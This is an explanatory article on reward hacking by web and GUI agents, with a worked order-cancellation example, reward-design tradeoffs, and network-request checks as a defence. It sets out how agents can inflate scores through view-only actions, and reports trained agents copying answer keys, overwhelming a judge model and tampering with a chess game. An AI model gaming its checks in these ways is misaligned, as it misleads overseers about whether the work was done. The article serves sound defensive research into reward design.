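# Preventing reward hacking in agents that operate web pages and apps: network checks, visibility tests and action penalties

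## How an interface agent is rewarded

An interface agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen or page by clicking, typing and scrolling. Researchers also call them GUI (graphical user interface) agents, web agents or computer-use agents. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the higher scores more frequent. The score, called the reward, is a proxy for whether the agent did what the user asked. That is often hard to check automatically, and the reward does not always match it. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

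### The loop of observation, action and reward

OpenAI released an early commercial interface agent in January 2025. According to its announcement, *Computer-Using Agent*, the company used reinforcement learning to build a model that works with the buttons, menus and text fields people see on a screen. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes how such a model runs. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions, such as clicking, scrolling, typing or pressing a key. The program carries them out in order and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no further actions.

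Training adds a reward to this loop. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent makes decisions step by step but sees only part of the true state. That state includes databases, files, application memory and network activity. The agent usually sees a screenshot or a text version of the page. The reward is usually 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and it arrives only at the end of a run, which may last 50 to 200 steps.

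A common way to turn rewards into learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The trainer samples a group of attempts at the same task and computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then makes the first attempt's actions more probable and the other attempts' actions less probable. When the only reward comes at the end, every action in the first attempt gets the same +1.73, whether it was a pointless scroll or the decisive click.

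### Three places to look for the result

A reward can check the stored state, the DOM (Document Object Model) or the rendered screen, and whoever writes it has to decide which to use. The stored state is the data the application keeps, such as database records. The DOM is the browser's internal tree of page elements. The rendered screen is what a person sees.

The DOM can hold text that is not on the screen. The browser draws a page from a second tree that leaves out elements with the style rule "display: none", although they stay in the DOM, as web.dev's *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint* explains. A program therefore gets different text depending on which property it reads. MDN's *Node* warns that textContent returns the text of every element, while innerText skips hidden ones. A style sheet can also place a euro sign before every price, and *The rendering pipeline* points out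 that this sign appears on the screen without a DOM element. Some evaluators' instructions distinguish text in the DOM from text a user can see. For example, the judging prompt in *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark of generated web pages, accepts hidden text as evidence about the DOM but not as proof that a user could see it.

The DOM and the screen can both differ from the stored state. *LiveUIBench* (2026) records a case in which a user asked for a wetland sensor's priority to be changed to medium. The interface confirmed the update and showed "Normal" as the selected label, but independent reads of the saved record returned low priority, even after a refresh and after the application was reopened. Reading the screen more carefully would not have exposed the error. An application can also save a change but keep showing the old text until someone reloads the page, in which case a screen check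 misses a task the agent completed.

### A constructed example: order 1043

In a hypothetical example, an online shop's page shows "Order 1043, processing", and the agent's task is to cancel the order. The same page has a collapsed help panel containing the sentence "Once an order has been cancelled, refunds take five days". A real cancellation sends a request to the shop's server and changes the order's record, and the page then shows "Order 1043 has been cancelled".

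The designer sets the reward to the share of the five words in that confirmation, "order 1043 has been cancelled", that appear anywhere in the page text, ignoring capitals and word order. The starting page already contains "order" and "1043", so the score starts at 2/5 = 0.4. This is a similarity reward, which increases as the page's text or image becomes more like a target.

The figure of 0.4 holds if the designer reads the page text with innerText and the shop hides the panel with "display: none". If the designer uses textContent instead, the text includes "has", "been" and "cancelled" from the collapsed panel, so the score is 1.0 before the agent acts.

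### What an action changes

Actions differ in how they can affect the evidence. A view-only action, such as scrolling down the order page or opening the help panel, changes the display but not the stored state. A no-effect action, such as clicking the blank margin or scrolling down when the page is already at the bottom, changes neither. A state-changing action, such as submitting the cancellation form or saving a new delivery address, changes the stored state.

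Opening a message is a borderline case. The agent opens it only to read it, and the click mostly changes the view, but many mail programs also mark the message as read. Because that mark is stored data, the click is state-changing by the definition. A check that compares the whole database before and after the click will detect the change, but a check that compares only the text and recipients of messages will miss it. In practice, the classification depends on which data someone decided to monitor.

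An action that appears to have no effect is easy to misjudge. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model that a correct click may leave the screen unchanged, for instance when it picks a colour before drawing. The next stroke depends on that colour, which the program holds in working memory, but the change may not appear on the display or in the saved data.

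The same division applies to whole tasks. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on older desktop software, separates tasks that should change data from tasks that should only look something up. For example, adding a billing code in a dental program must change the database, while looking up an extension in a code editor must leave the list of installed extensions unchanged. For tasks that should change data, the benchmark requires the intended change and no unexpected changes in the data it monitors.

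### Kinds of reward

A hand-written reward is computed by rules or code, like the score for order 1043. The rule-based baseline in *PRO-CUA* (2026) is another example, and it scores single steps against a recorded successful run. It checks whether the output has the right format (with a weight of only 0.1), whether the type of action matches, how much any typed text overlaps with the recorded text, and whether the click lands inside the right box. This kind of step scoring needs a reference action for every step, and it gives little reward to a different but equally good route to the goal. A learned reward comes from a trained model, which here includes a general language model prompted to judge.

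An outcome reward scores the final result, while a process reward scores how the agent carried out the steps. The order 1043 score is an outcome reward if the trainer reads it once, at the end. It becomes a process reward if the trainer rewards each rise in the score as it happens. Process rewards help with long runs that would otherwise get only one number at the end, and some systems combine them with outcome rewards. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) adds a process term to the GRPO advantage and includes outcome-only training as one of the comparisons. Its tasks come from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark whose scripts check the final state.

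Rewards for interface agents have become more general over time. According to *GSAR* (2026), early rewards checked whether a predicted click fell in the right position, then came task-specific verification scripts, and then models that judge whole runs. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark for phone agents, is an example of the second stage. It mostly reads files, databases and settings because its designers found these more durable than "superficial UI changes".

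Hu and colleagues sort current practice into three tiers and arrange them by accuracy against generality:

| Tier in the survey | How it scores | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Code checks a click position, URL, DOM change or form state | Cheap, precise, reproducible | Covers only what the rule describes |
| Learned | A function with trained or adaptive parameters gives graded scores | Frequent feedback during a run | Agents can exploit superficial visual cues |
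| LLM-as-judge | A general model assesses the run | Handles tasks too vague for rules | The judge can hallucinate success |

The last two tiers are both learned rewards in the sense used here, but the survey's tiers overlap. GUI-G² gives a click more credit the closer it lands to the centre of its target. The survey places it in both the rule-based tier and the learned one, although a formula based on the target's size sets how fast the credit falls off. The reason for grading clicks is that a yes-or-no rule treats a click one pixel outside the box the same as one at the far edge of the screen, so the agent gets no signal that it was close. In the judge tier, the survey describes attempts to reduce wrong approvals. ZeroGUI, for example, queries the judge several times and counts a success only if the answers are unanimous.

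Hu and colleagues define the ideal reward as 1 for completing the task plus a weighted bonus for progress at each step. They note that too little feedback on progress slows learning, while too much invites reward hacking. They are optimistic about training agents on interfaces because interfaces offer relatively objective evidence, such as the URL the agent has reached, a changed DOM or a confirmed database transaction. A changed DOM deserves less trust than a confirmed transaction, because a view-only action can change the DOM without, for example, cancelling an order. Hu and colleagues also concede that verifiable rewards are not necessarily "complete, ungameable, or reliable".

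### Wrong verdicts, and why training seeks them out

A false positive is a failed run that the reward scores as a success, and a false negative is a successful run that it scores as a failure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of reward errors in language-model training, defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that earn the reward and the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that do not. Applying these terms to a graded score requires a pass mark. If the pass mark for order 1043 is 1.0, a run whose page scores 1.0 while the record still shows "processing" is a false positive. If the shop rewords its confirmation to "Cancellation complete", a real cancellation becomes a false negative.

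False negatives, where a check fails a successful run, are fairly common. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit of 150 "fail" verdicts from five computer-use benchmarks, in which 15.3% were wrong. The audit did not examine passes, so it gives no rate for false positives, which matter more for reward hacking, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues. An agent can find a flaw in a check through repeated feedback, without access to the check's code.

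On a fixed test, false positives have a limited effect. If the check wrongly passes 2 runs in 100, the reported success rate is 2 points too high. In training, the runs that earn reward determine what the agent does next, so the error rate itself changes. If three of four attempts at order 1043 end at 0.4 and the fourth ends at 1.0, the formula gives the same advantages as before, +1.73 and −0.58, regardless of how the fourth attempt reached 1.0. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". The risk is especially high for a task that the agent can rarely do honestly, since a false positive may then be the only high score in the group.

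*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this under controlled conditions. Two language models were trained on sums with decimal numbers, using a checker deliberately broken so that any answer containing a chosen keyword passed. According to figures from Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a sound checker, stalled at 64.3% when the keyword was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". "Certainly" appeared alongside ordinary working, whereas "python" led the model to write code and make up its output. False negatives did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums, though later than it otherwise would have. The result depended more on how often the trigger appeared at the start, and whether it accompanied right or wrong answers, than on the overall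 error rate.

False positives do not always grow in this way. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on a standard set of programming tasks whose few tests let some wrong programs pass, and compared them with models trained on a much larger set of tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out tasks, the two groups ended 0.20 points apart, and the share of false positives did not rise over 400 training steps. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang limits the claims to that scale.

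The two results are consistent if what matters is whether a single trick works on many tasks. A keyword that always passes does. Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and each was wrong in its own way, so what the model learned from one was of little use in earning reward on the next. Rewards for interface agents may or may not allow a trick that works across tasks. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act through tools, reports a case where the reward did. During training, the agent learned to put strings resembling increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the model judge and led it to approve failed attempts across search tasks until the developers added a style check. A reward that counts matching words on a page has the same weakness when a site's help text repeats the wording of its confirmation messages.

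## How agents raise the score without doing the task

The evidence for the methods in this section varies widely. Researchers have seen trained models use some of them. Others are gaps that designers found in a checker, which agents may or may not exploit. A few exist only as worked examples, including the scrolling and panel tricks, which are the easiest to explain.

### Opening a panel, closing it and scrolling

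In the order 1043 example, the innerText version of the reward starts at 0.4. The agent clicks the help heading, which opens a panel with a sentence about refunds that contains the three missing words, "has", "been" and "cancelled". All five target words are now on the page, so this view-only action raises the score to 1.0, the same score a real cancellation would get. The shop has received no cancellation request, and the order is still recorded as "processing".

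The problem gets worse if the trainer rewards each increase in the score and ignores decreases. Opening the panel then earns 0.6. Closing it returns the score to 0.4 without a penalty, so the agent can earn another 0.6 by opening it again, whereas it earns 0.6 for cancelling the order only once. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, one opens the panel five times (3.0), one cancels the order (0.6) and two do nothing (0). The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 1.24, so the advantages are +1.70 for the panel, −0.24 for the cancellation and −0.73 for each idle attempt. Because the cancellation has a negative advantage, training would make it less likely even though it completed the task.

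Subtracting decreases from the reward would make each cycle add nothing to the total. Potential-based shaping works this way, and *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) used it for updates to page elements. However, an agent that opens the panel once and leaves it open still keeps its 0.6.

An agent can raise the score in a similar way by scrolling if the reward reads only the text on screen. Suppose the shop displays the help sentence at the foot of a long page. At the top of the page, the score is 0.4. At the bottom, the order line is off screen, but the help sentence supplies "order", "has", "been" and "cancelled", so the score is 0.8. If the reward counts increases in the score but ignores decreases, the agent gains 0.4 each time it scrolls from top to bottom.

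With textContent, the score is already 1.0 at the start, so every attempt ends with a score of 1.0. Each score then equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task.

Two searches of arXiv found no published case of a trained agent scrolling to hidden text, or toggling a page's styling, to gain similarity reward. The searches did not cover blogs or news reports, so they are only weak evidence that this has never happened.

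The closest observed case is a text task with no interface. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a reward for resembling critiques that people had written. The first version of the reward measured recall, or how much of the human critique the model's output covered. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The score for order 1043 also measures recall. It counts only the target words on the page, so adding text can never lower it.

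The researchers then tried a similarity measure based on F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the output that matches. Late in long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the model that computes the similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

A similar change to order 1043 would help, but only up to a point. Suppose the page shows nothing except the order line and, when the panel is open, the help sentence, and the reward computes F1 over distinct words:

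| Page | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start ("Order 1043, processing") | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.50 |
| Help panel open | 5/12 | 5/5 | 0.59 |
| Order really cancelled, panel closed | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.00 |

Opening the panel now raises the score by 0.09, while cancelling raises it by 0.50. But if the trainer still rewards every increase, six cycles of reopening the panel add up to 0.53, which is more than the agent gets for cancelling.

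### Rewards for changing the screen

Some rewards have no target text and pay for change itself. Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenExplorer*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to explore a Linux desktop. The prompt gave it no task beyond exploring as much as possible in ten steps. Two of the reward's terms compare the screen just before an action with the screen just after it:

visual change = 1 − similarity(screenshot before, screenshot after)

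text change = 1 − similarity(screen text before, screen text after)

If a scroll produces a screenshot with a similarity of 0.7 to the previous one, the visual term is 0.3. Scrolling back adds another 0.3, because the similarity is the same in both directions. An agent also gets a reward both for opening a panel and for closing it, so these terms reward toggling more than a reward for increases would. They apply to each action separately. Niu and colleagues treat all the actions from their eight parallel runs as one GRPO group, so a single scroll can get a positive advantage whatever the rest of the run achieved.

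Some other terms in the full reward discourage toggling. One is the average difference between each screen before the action and each screen after it. If an agent alternates between two screens, about half of these comparisons are between identical screens, so the average is only about half the difference between the two. Another term gives the agent more reward when a second model, called a world model, fails to predict the next screen. The world model trains on the agent's own actions, so it should learn to predict a panel that keeps opening and closing, and that part of the reward should shrink.

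The terms that toggling can exploit are also useful. When the researchers removed the two immediate-change terms, the agent often got stuck on actions that did nothing. It learned to open the browser but explored little beyond that. Removing the world model did even more harm.

Niu and colleagues saw agents get stuck on content that is always new, for instance by clicking the first news item or opening video sites. Exploration researchers call this the "noisy TV problem", after an agent that keeps watching TV static because it cannot predict it. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, learned to browse through images, which earned more reward. In both cases, agents collected a screen-change reward through view-only actions or something close to them. Niu and colleagues do not report an agent that scrolled back and forth or toggled a panel for reward. Scrolling appears in their examples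 as an ordinary skill, such as moving down a news page to read more.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the reward is for. Niu and colleagues wanted exploration, and an agent that looks through images is exploring in a narrow sense. If a designer added the same terms to the reward for cancelling an order, to make a passive agent more active, the agent could earn reward by browsing the shop's photographs instead of cancelling.

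Their main measure of success, the average diversity of the screens visited, rose from 0.21 to 0.51 for the smaller model. It has a related weakness because it uses the same similarity function as the reward. An agent that alternates between two screens would score low, since those screens would keep matching, but an agent that pages through unrelated pictures would score high.

At each step the agent also writes a short statement of intent, and two reward terms increase with the statement's similarity to the text on the screen. After about 100 training steps, the gains from exploration levelled off, and the agent raised its reward by improving its statements instead. They became more likely to repeat text from the page, such as the title of a product it was about to click. Niu and colleagues regard this as an improvement because the statements became more specific, and it probably is one.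 But it also shows that a similarity reward can change what an agent writes after the rewards for its actions have stopped rising.

### Partial credit for a single step

Scoring single steps can reward actions that are only superficially right. *RMSWeb* (2026), a training method for web agents, gives examples from general text-similarity scoring, which rates a click on element 18 as almost identical to a click on element 19, although the two may do quite different things. It also rates an amount of 1000 as close to 100, and a web address with the wrong date as close to the right one. *RMSWeb* therefore compares the type of action first, then the fields that matter to the task, and uses text similarity only within a matching field. Designers identified these weaknesses in a scoring rule, and an agent can benefit from them without learning a trick, because an honest mistake already earns most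 of the reward.

*Shop-R1* (2025) trains a model to imitate people shopping online, and its reward adds up points for parts of an action. For typing a query and submitting it, the agent gets 0.3 for the right type of action, 0.1 for naming any text box and 0.1 for typing any text. It can therefore get 0.5 even if the text is wrong. Further credit depends on how closely the text matches what the person typed, and is given only above a similarity threshold such as 0.75. The designers also worried that an agent would keep choosing "terminate", a simple action that earns easy points, so they gave more weight to the harder parts of an action. They present the weighting as prevention, so they may not have seen the behaviour themselves.

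*BTL-UI* (2025) claims that separate rewards for the type of action and for its details, such as click coordinates, will lead to reward hacking and keep the agent from understanding its actions. Its own reward for a command is 1 if both parts are right and 0 otherwise. This stops an agent from earning reward by getting only the easy part right, but it also means that a half-correct action gets the same reward as a completely wrong one.

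### Empty checks in reward code

Many training sets now rely on language models to write the reward code, which can introduce another flaw by giving credit without checking the work. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 32,112 training tasks for computer-use agents built this way, across 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications. The paper prohibits six patterns in reward scripts. One is a success flag that the code sets to true without computing anything, such as "chart_verified = True". Another is giving credit because a file exists, without checking its contents. The list also includes functions that return 0.5 or 1.0 without inspecting the environment, and comments that assume a result is correct instead of code that checks it.

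Wang and colleagues' first defence is to have different models write the task's data and the reward. One model, the Generator, writes a script that sets up the starting state and another that produces the state after the task has been done correctly. A second model, the Discriminator, writes the reward. It can read the task description and query the state of the two resulting machines, but it cannot open the Generator's scripts or working files. They separate the two jobs because, when one model does both, the reward tends to check whether the construction steps happened instead of whether the task is complete.

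A coordinating program then accepts a task only if all of the following hold:

- both of the Generator's scripts run without errors;
- the finished state scores exactly 1.0;
- the starting state scores exactly 0.0;
- the reward script contains none of the six forbidden patterns.

The coordinator tests the last condition with a static scan, which matches text patterns and walks through the program's syntax tree without running the code. A match ends the round, and the pattern goes back to the Discriminator as feedback. After five failed rounds, the pipeline drops the task.

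The scan is needed because it examines the code itself and catches empty checks that the two test states miss. For example, suppose the task is to create a report, and the script gives full marks when a file with the right name exists. The file is missing at the start, so the score is 0.0, and present at the end, so the score is 1.0. The script passes both tests, yet an agent could earn full marks by saving a blank file.

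In the order 1043 example, a flawed reward could still pass. Both versions of the original reward would fail, because they score the starting page 0.4 or 1.0 instead of 0. But a designer could rescale the innerText version so that 0.4 becomes 0 and 1.0 stays at 1. It would then pass, because the starting page would score 0, the cancelled order would score 1, and the code would contain no forbidden pattern. The page with the help panel open would also score 1, but this would go undetected because neither test state includes the open panel.

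Wang and colleagues later apply filters that might catch such a case. Several language models vote on each task, with hacking risk as one criterion. A strong agent then attempts the task, and a vision-language model judges the attempt so that its verdict can be compared with the script's score. The votes removed about 3,100 tasks, and the attempts removed another 1,278. This comparison exposes the help panel only if the strong agent happens to open it.

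The published examples contain gaps too. One task asks the agent to make a code editor treat two kinds of file as JSON and HTML. Its reward script gives 0.35 if the relevant setting contains any entry, which is similar to giving credit for the existence of a file, something the scan forbids. Another task asks for spreadsheet formulas that pad employee numbers with zeros. Its script gives 0.30 for formulas that refer to the right cells, but it only looks for the cell names in the text, so typing "A2" to "A6" as plain words would earn the 0.30. Wang and colleagues do not discuss these two gaps or report an agent that used them, but they do say that checks with loose criteria may remain.

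The effect of a gap worth 0.30 depends on the training formula. In a group of 16 attempts where 15 score 0, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the remaining attempt an advantage of about +3.87, whether it scored 0.30 or 1.0. Wang and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide, so the advantage is +0.28 for a score of 0.30 and +0.94 for a score of 1.0. They say they skip the division because it amplifies noise, but skipping it also prevents a small exploit from getting the same advantage as a full success.

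The imitation web applications also keep some view-only actions out of the score. Their reports of which data changed during a run leave out fields such as the time someone last viewed an item, so opening a message does not count as progress merely because the application recorded the view.

The training results are some evidence that the models mainly learned to do the tasks. The smaller of the two models improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of OSWorld whose checks were not part of the training rewards. A model that had mainly learned to exploit gaps in the training checks would be unlikely to improve there. The result does not rule out gaming on particular tasks, and the largest runs used only one random seed each.

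### Text dumps and untouched files

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes similar weaknesses in checkers for office work. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and examined 38 of the company's own tasks along with tasks from OSWorld 2.0. Some checks search a document for certain words or numbers without regard to where they appear, so an agent can get 1.0 by pasting the expected figures into a block of text with no table or labels. Other checks reward overlap with expected wording, so an agent can score by copying the instructions into its document. Where checks are very weak, a blank template or an unedited original file can score over 80%.

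Shi and colleagues are less clear about how often agents do these things. Their example for the point about keywords comes from other research by Scale, in which an agent that was supposed to beat a chess engine edited the board until the engine resigned. They call pasting in numbers the same trick against a weaker check, but the chess agent tampered with the game itself and faced no keyword search. Their keyword case is best read as evidence of a flaw in checkers. They do report one trained agent cheating in office work. Asked to write two financial risk reports, it opened the file with the expected answers, copied them word for word and passed.

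Shi and colleagues make the same distinction between a check that an agent could game and a case where an agent did game it, and they warn against treating a weak check as proof of cheating. A designer can fix a weak check by recomputing the results from the submitted work, but catching an agent that copied an answer key requires a record of what the agent did.

In one experiment, coding models wrote 603 checkers, and every one gave the reference answer a perfect score. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document, the kind of error that would make it useless to a client. None of the 38 checkers failed the document, and 25 still gave it a score of 1.0. The other 13 detected the error, but it was one item among many, so the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

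This is a harder test than the two states in CUA-Gym because it uses a nearly correct document. Agents produce many such documents as they improve at a task. If a check cannot distinguish these from correct ones, the agent has no incentive to get the last number right, even if it never tries to cheat.

### Giving credit only when every value is right

One response is to withhold credit until several things are right together. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this in a benchmark for coding agents. In one task, the agent writes a program that computes the layout of web pages from their CSS, the language that controls how pages look. Most elements on a page have the value "display: block", which puts each on its own line, so a program could often be right by printing "display: block" for every element.

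Suppose eight of a page's ten elements are blocks. A program that always answers "block" would score 80% on a check that compared only this value. The benchmark's check credits an element only if all of its layout values are right, so the program fails. The safeguard is against a trick the designers anticipated. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own checkers during development, but their published examples of successful attacks do not include this one, and it does not involve an interface agent changing a page's styling for reward. A check on order 1043 could apply the same principle by requiring the order number and the new status to appear in the same line.

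*ReLook* (2025), which trains models to write web pages, uses a simpler condition. A vision model scores screenshots of the page, and the reward is 0 if the code does not produce a valid screenshot. Without that condition, code that looks plausible but does not run might earn credit. Early in training, however, the model's code often fails to run, so rewards are rare. The designers therefore added instructions to every prompt to write code that a browser can display.

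Strict checks can also give too little credit. Shi and colleagues describe an OSWorld 2.0 task in which the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist from ten files. The checker makes one comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model got 0 on this task and two weaker models got 1. Shi and colleagues recommend a strict condition for the few facts that decide whether the work is usable, and graded credit for the rest. Under this approach, the reward for order 1043 would be 0 unless the order's status had changed to "cancelled", and the wording on the page could add credit only if it had.

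## The case for checking network requests

To base the reward for order 1043 on the order's status, the designer needs evidence that the status changed. One source is the traffic between the browser and the shop's server. When the agent submits the cancellation form, the browser sends a request, and the shop acts on it. Opening the help panel, scrolling or changing the page's styling does not submit the form. If the reward requires the cancellation request, an agent cannot earn it just by viewing text that matches the goal.

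*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, supports such a requirement by arguing that a web agent's reward should check "the goal, not a stand-in for it". The reward should check for the right page, the right field values and the intended final state, and give no credit for success until all three are in place. The guide adds that a browser agent exploits a bug in its reward by taking real actions.

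### Telling a write from a read

An HTTP request has a method, an address and sometimes data, called the payload. A GET request normally retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests normally create, change or remove something on the server. The server replies with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page, and usually a body, such as the text of the next page.

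Scrolling can also send requests, because many pages load more data as the user moves down. Scrolling through a long list of orders, for example, might send GET /orders?page=2. If any request earned the reward, the agent could get it by scrolling, as it can with a reward for changing the screen. The reward therefore has to depend on a specific request. The *NetworkEventEvaluator* reference page from ServiceNow, a software company that maintains a web-agent benchmark, gives an example of a background request that only reads data. The browser fills a table of orders by sending a GET request with a parameter that names the table and a header that marks the request as coming from a script.

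The HTTP method alone does not always separate reads from writes. Some applications change data in response to a GET, for instance by marking a message as read when its page loads, and others use POST for searches. Applications built on GraphQL, a query language for web data, often send reads and writes to the same address by POST, so only the payload distinguishes them.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably a request's method, address and payload identify a write. The benchmark has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as placing orders and booking appointments. For each task, a person completed the work and identified the address pattern, method and required payload fields of the final request that would commit it. A browser extension blocks any request that fits this description before it reaches the website, so an agent can go through a whole checkout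 without buying anything. In the 153 human runs, the extension blocked the right request every time and never blocked navigation traffic.

This is good evidence that the check does not confuse ordinary page loads with the final write. However, people made these runs, and none of them was trying to trigger the pattern by a shortcut. The researchers also left out tasks with several irreversible writes, which are harder to describe by a single request.

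### Recorded traffic in World of Bits

Researchers have used recorded web traffic to train agents since at least 2017. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform where agents used a keyboard and mouse to complete tasks on web pages. They wanted each task to have a well-defined reward and to stay reproducible even as websites changed. Crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions and demonstrated the answers on real websites. The researchers cached the HTTP traffic to make an approximate offline copy of each site, then trained agents on the tasks by imitation and reinforcement learning.

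An offline copy of this kind can return only previously recorded responses. If order 1043 were on such a copy, the agent could submit the cancellation form, but no working shop would cancel the order and store its new status. The submitted form data would then be the most direct evidence of what the agent had asked the shop to do.

Every request check also has to ignore parameters that change on each visit, such as timestamps and session tokens. *Weblica* (2026), a more recent system for training visual web agents, replays recorded sessions to the agents. It finds and removes these parameters before comparing requests, because otherwise a new request would not match the recording even if the agent did exactly the same thing. A check on order 1043 would likewise have to ignore the session token but still compare the order number.

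### How WebArena Verified scores a run

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) applied network checks to an established benchmark. The original WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), WebArena scored tasks by checking the website's resulting state, the text of the agent's answer or the browser's final address. The new version scores every run from two files.

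The first file is the network trace, a log in HAR format of the requests and responses that a browser automation tool such as Playwright records while the agent works. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains how the evaluator then sorts the requests. If the headers show that the browser was loading a document, the evaluator counts a GET as a navigation event and a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE as a modification event. It puts other traffic in a third category.

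The task's definition describes the expected request, and the evaluator looks for it in the trace. The address can match exactly, by its beginning or by a pattern. The definition can also specify:

- query parameters, which are values attached to the end of an address;
- posted data, such as the fields of a form;
- the referer, a header that names the page the request came from;
- the status code of the response.

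In one of ServiceNow's examples, the agent has to open a sales report for 1 to 28 February 2023. The evaluator ignores the session identifier and the timestamp but requires both dates.

By default, the evaluator checks for a GET request with a status of 200, which suits page visits. A check on a submitted form often needs a different method. It often needs a different status too, because many sites respond to a form with status 302, which redirects the browser to another page.

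Another default is the last-event rule, which ServiceNow describes in two ways. According to the general guide, the evaluator checks the most recent event. According to the reference page, it finds the events with the right address and headers, then checks only the last of those against the other conditions. Suppose an agent cancels order 1043 and then returns to the shop's home page. Under the first description, the run fails because the last event is the visit to the home page. Under the second, the run can pass because the evaluator ignores that visit, which has the wrong address. If the designer turns the rule off, any matching event is enough.

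The second file contains the agent's answer in a fixed JSON format. The agent states whether it retrieved data, changed data or navigated, whether it succeeded, and what data it found. The evaluator converts values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. A task counts as a success only if all its checks pass.

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains why the agent must report the type of task it performed. Suppose an agent must retrieve data, and it opens the right page but reads nothing from it. The original benchmark could pass this run because it checked only the page. The new version fails it because the agent reports a navigation instead of a retrieval. This catches an agent that misunderstood the task, but a trained agent could learn to report the expected type without doing the work. When a task changes data, the answer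 contains no retrieved values, so the network trace is the only evidence beyond the agent's own claim.

### What the released evaluator checks

The paper's abstract says that the benchmark will "verify backend state for state-changing tasks", but the released package does this only indirectly. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* takes the agent's answer and the network trace as input. It can score an old run when none of the websites is running, so it cannot be querying their databases. It checks that the browser sent a particular request and that the server returned a particular status, and the designer infers from this that the stored state changed.

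Researchers outside the project describe the evaluator the same way. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a web-access tool whose developers ran 789 of the 812 tasks, says the evaluator checks final responses and recorded interactions. The abstract may also describe an earlier version of the benchmark, because it lists 137 tasks in the "Hard" subset, while the package contains 258.

Some of the original WebArena's checks looked at the website after the run, which, for tasks that change data, is closer to the outcome than checking network requests. ServiceNow's main objection to the old checks is that they were fragile, because they found elements on the page by position or attributes and a change in layout could break them. A request to the server usually stays the same when a designer moves a button. ServiceNow also values being able to rescore old runs, which helps when someone finds a mistake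 in a check.

These arguments mostly concern false negatives, as does the published result. El hattami and colleagues audited all 812 tasks and report that the new version reduced false negatives by about 11% for their baseline agent. They also clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired faulty evaluations and replaced the comparison of text fragments, so the network checks may account for only part of the improvement. The abstract includes no matching figure for false positives.

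The audit probably missed some problems. *Securing Web Agents* used the revised instructions and still classed 42 of 623 single-site tasks (6.7%) as too ambiguous or impossible to complete reliably.

*WebArena Verified* and *ClawBench* use request checks to evaluate agents. Neither reports training an agent with such a check as the reward and then looking for new exploits. The case for using request checks to prevent reward hacking therefore rests on how the checks work, with little direct evidence of how agents respond to them.

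### The request for order 1043

Suppose the shop's cancellation form sends its data to /orders/cancel, and the shop redirects the browser to the order page when it accepts a cancellation. The designer could then require a request with these properties:

| Property | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Method | POST |
| Address | /orders/cancel |
| Posted data | order_id = 1043, confirm = yes |
| Response status | 302 |

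The reward is 1 if the trace contains this request and 0 otherwise. The agent's possible actions now score as follows:

| Action | Request | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the help panel | None | 0 |
| Scrolls down the list of orders | GET /orders?page=2 | 0 |
| Opens the cancellation form | GET /orders/cancel?order_id=1043 | 0 |
| Cancels order 1034 by mistake | POST /orders/cancel, order_id = 1034 | 0 |
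| Cancels order 1043 | POST /orders/cancel, order_id = 1043 | 1 |

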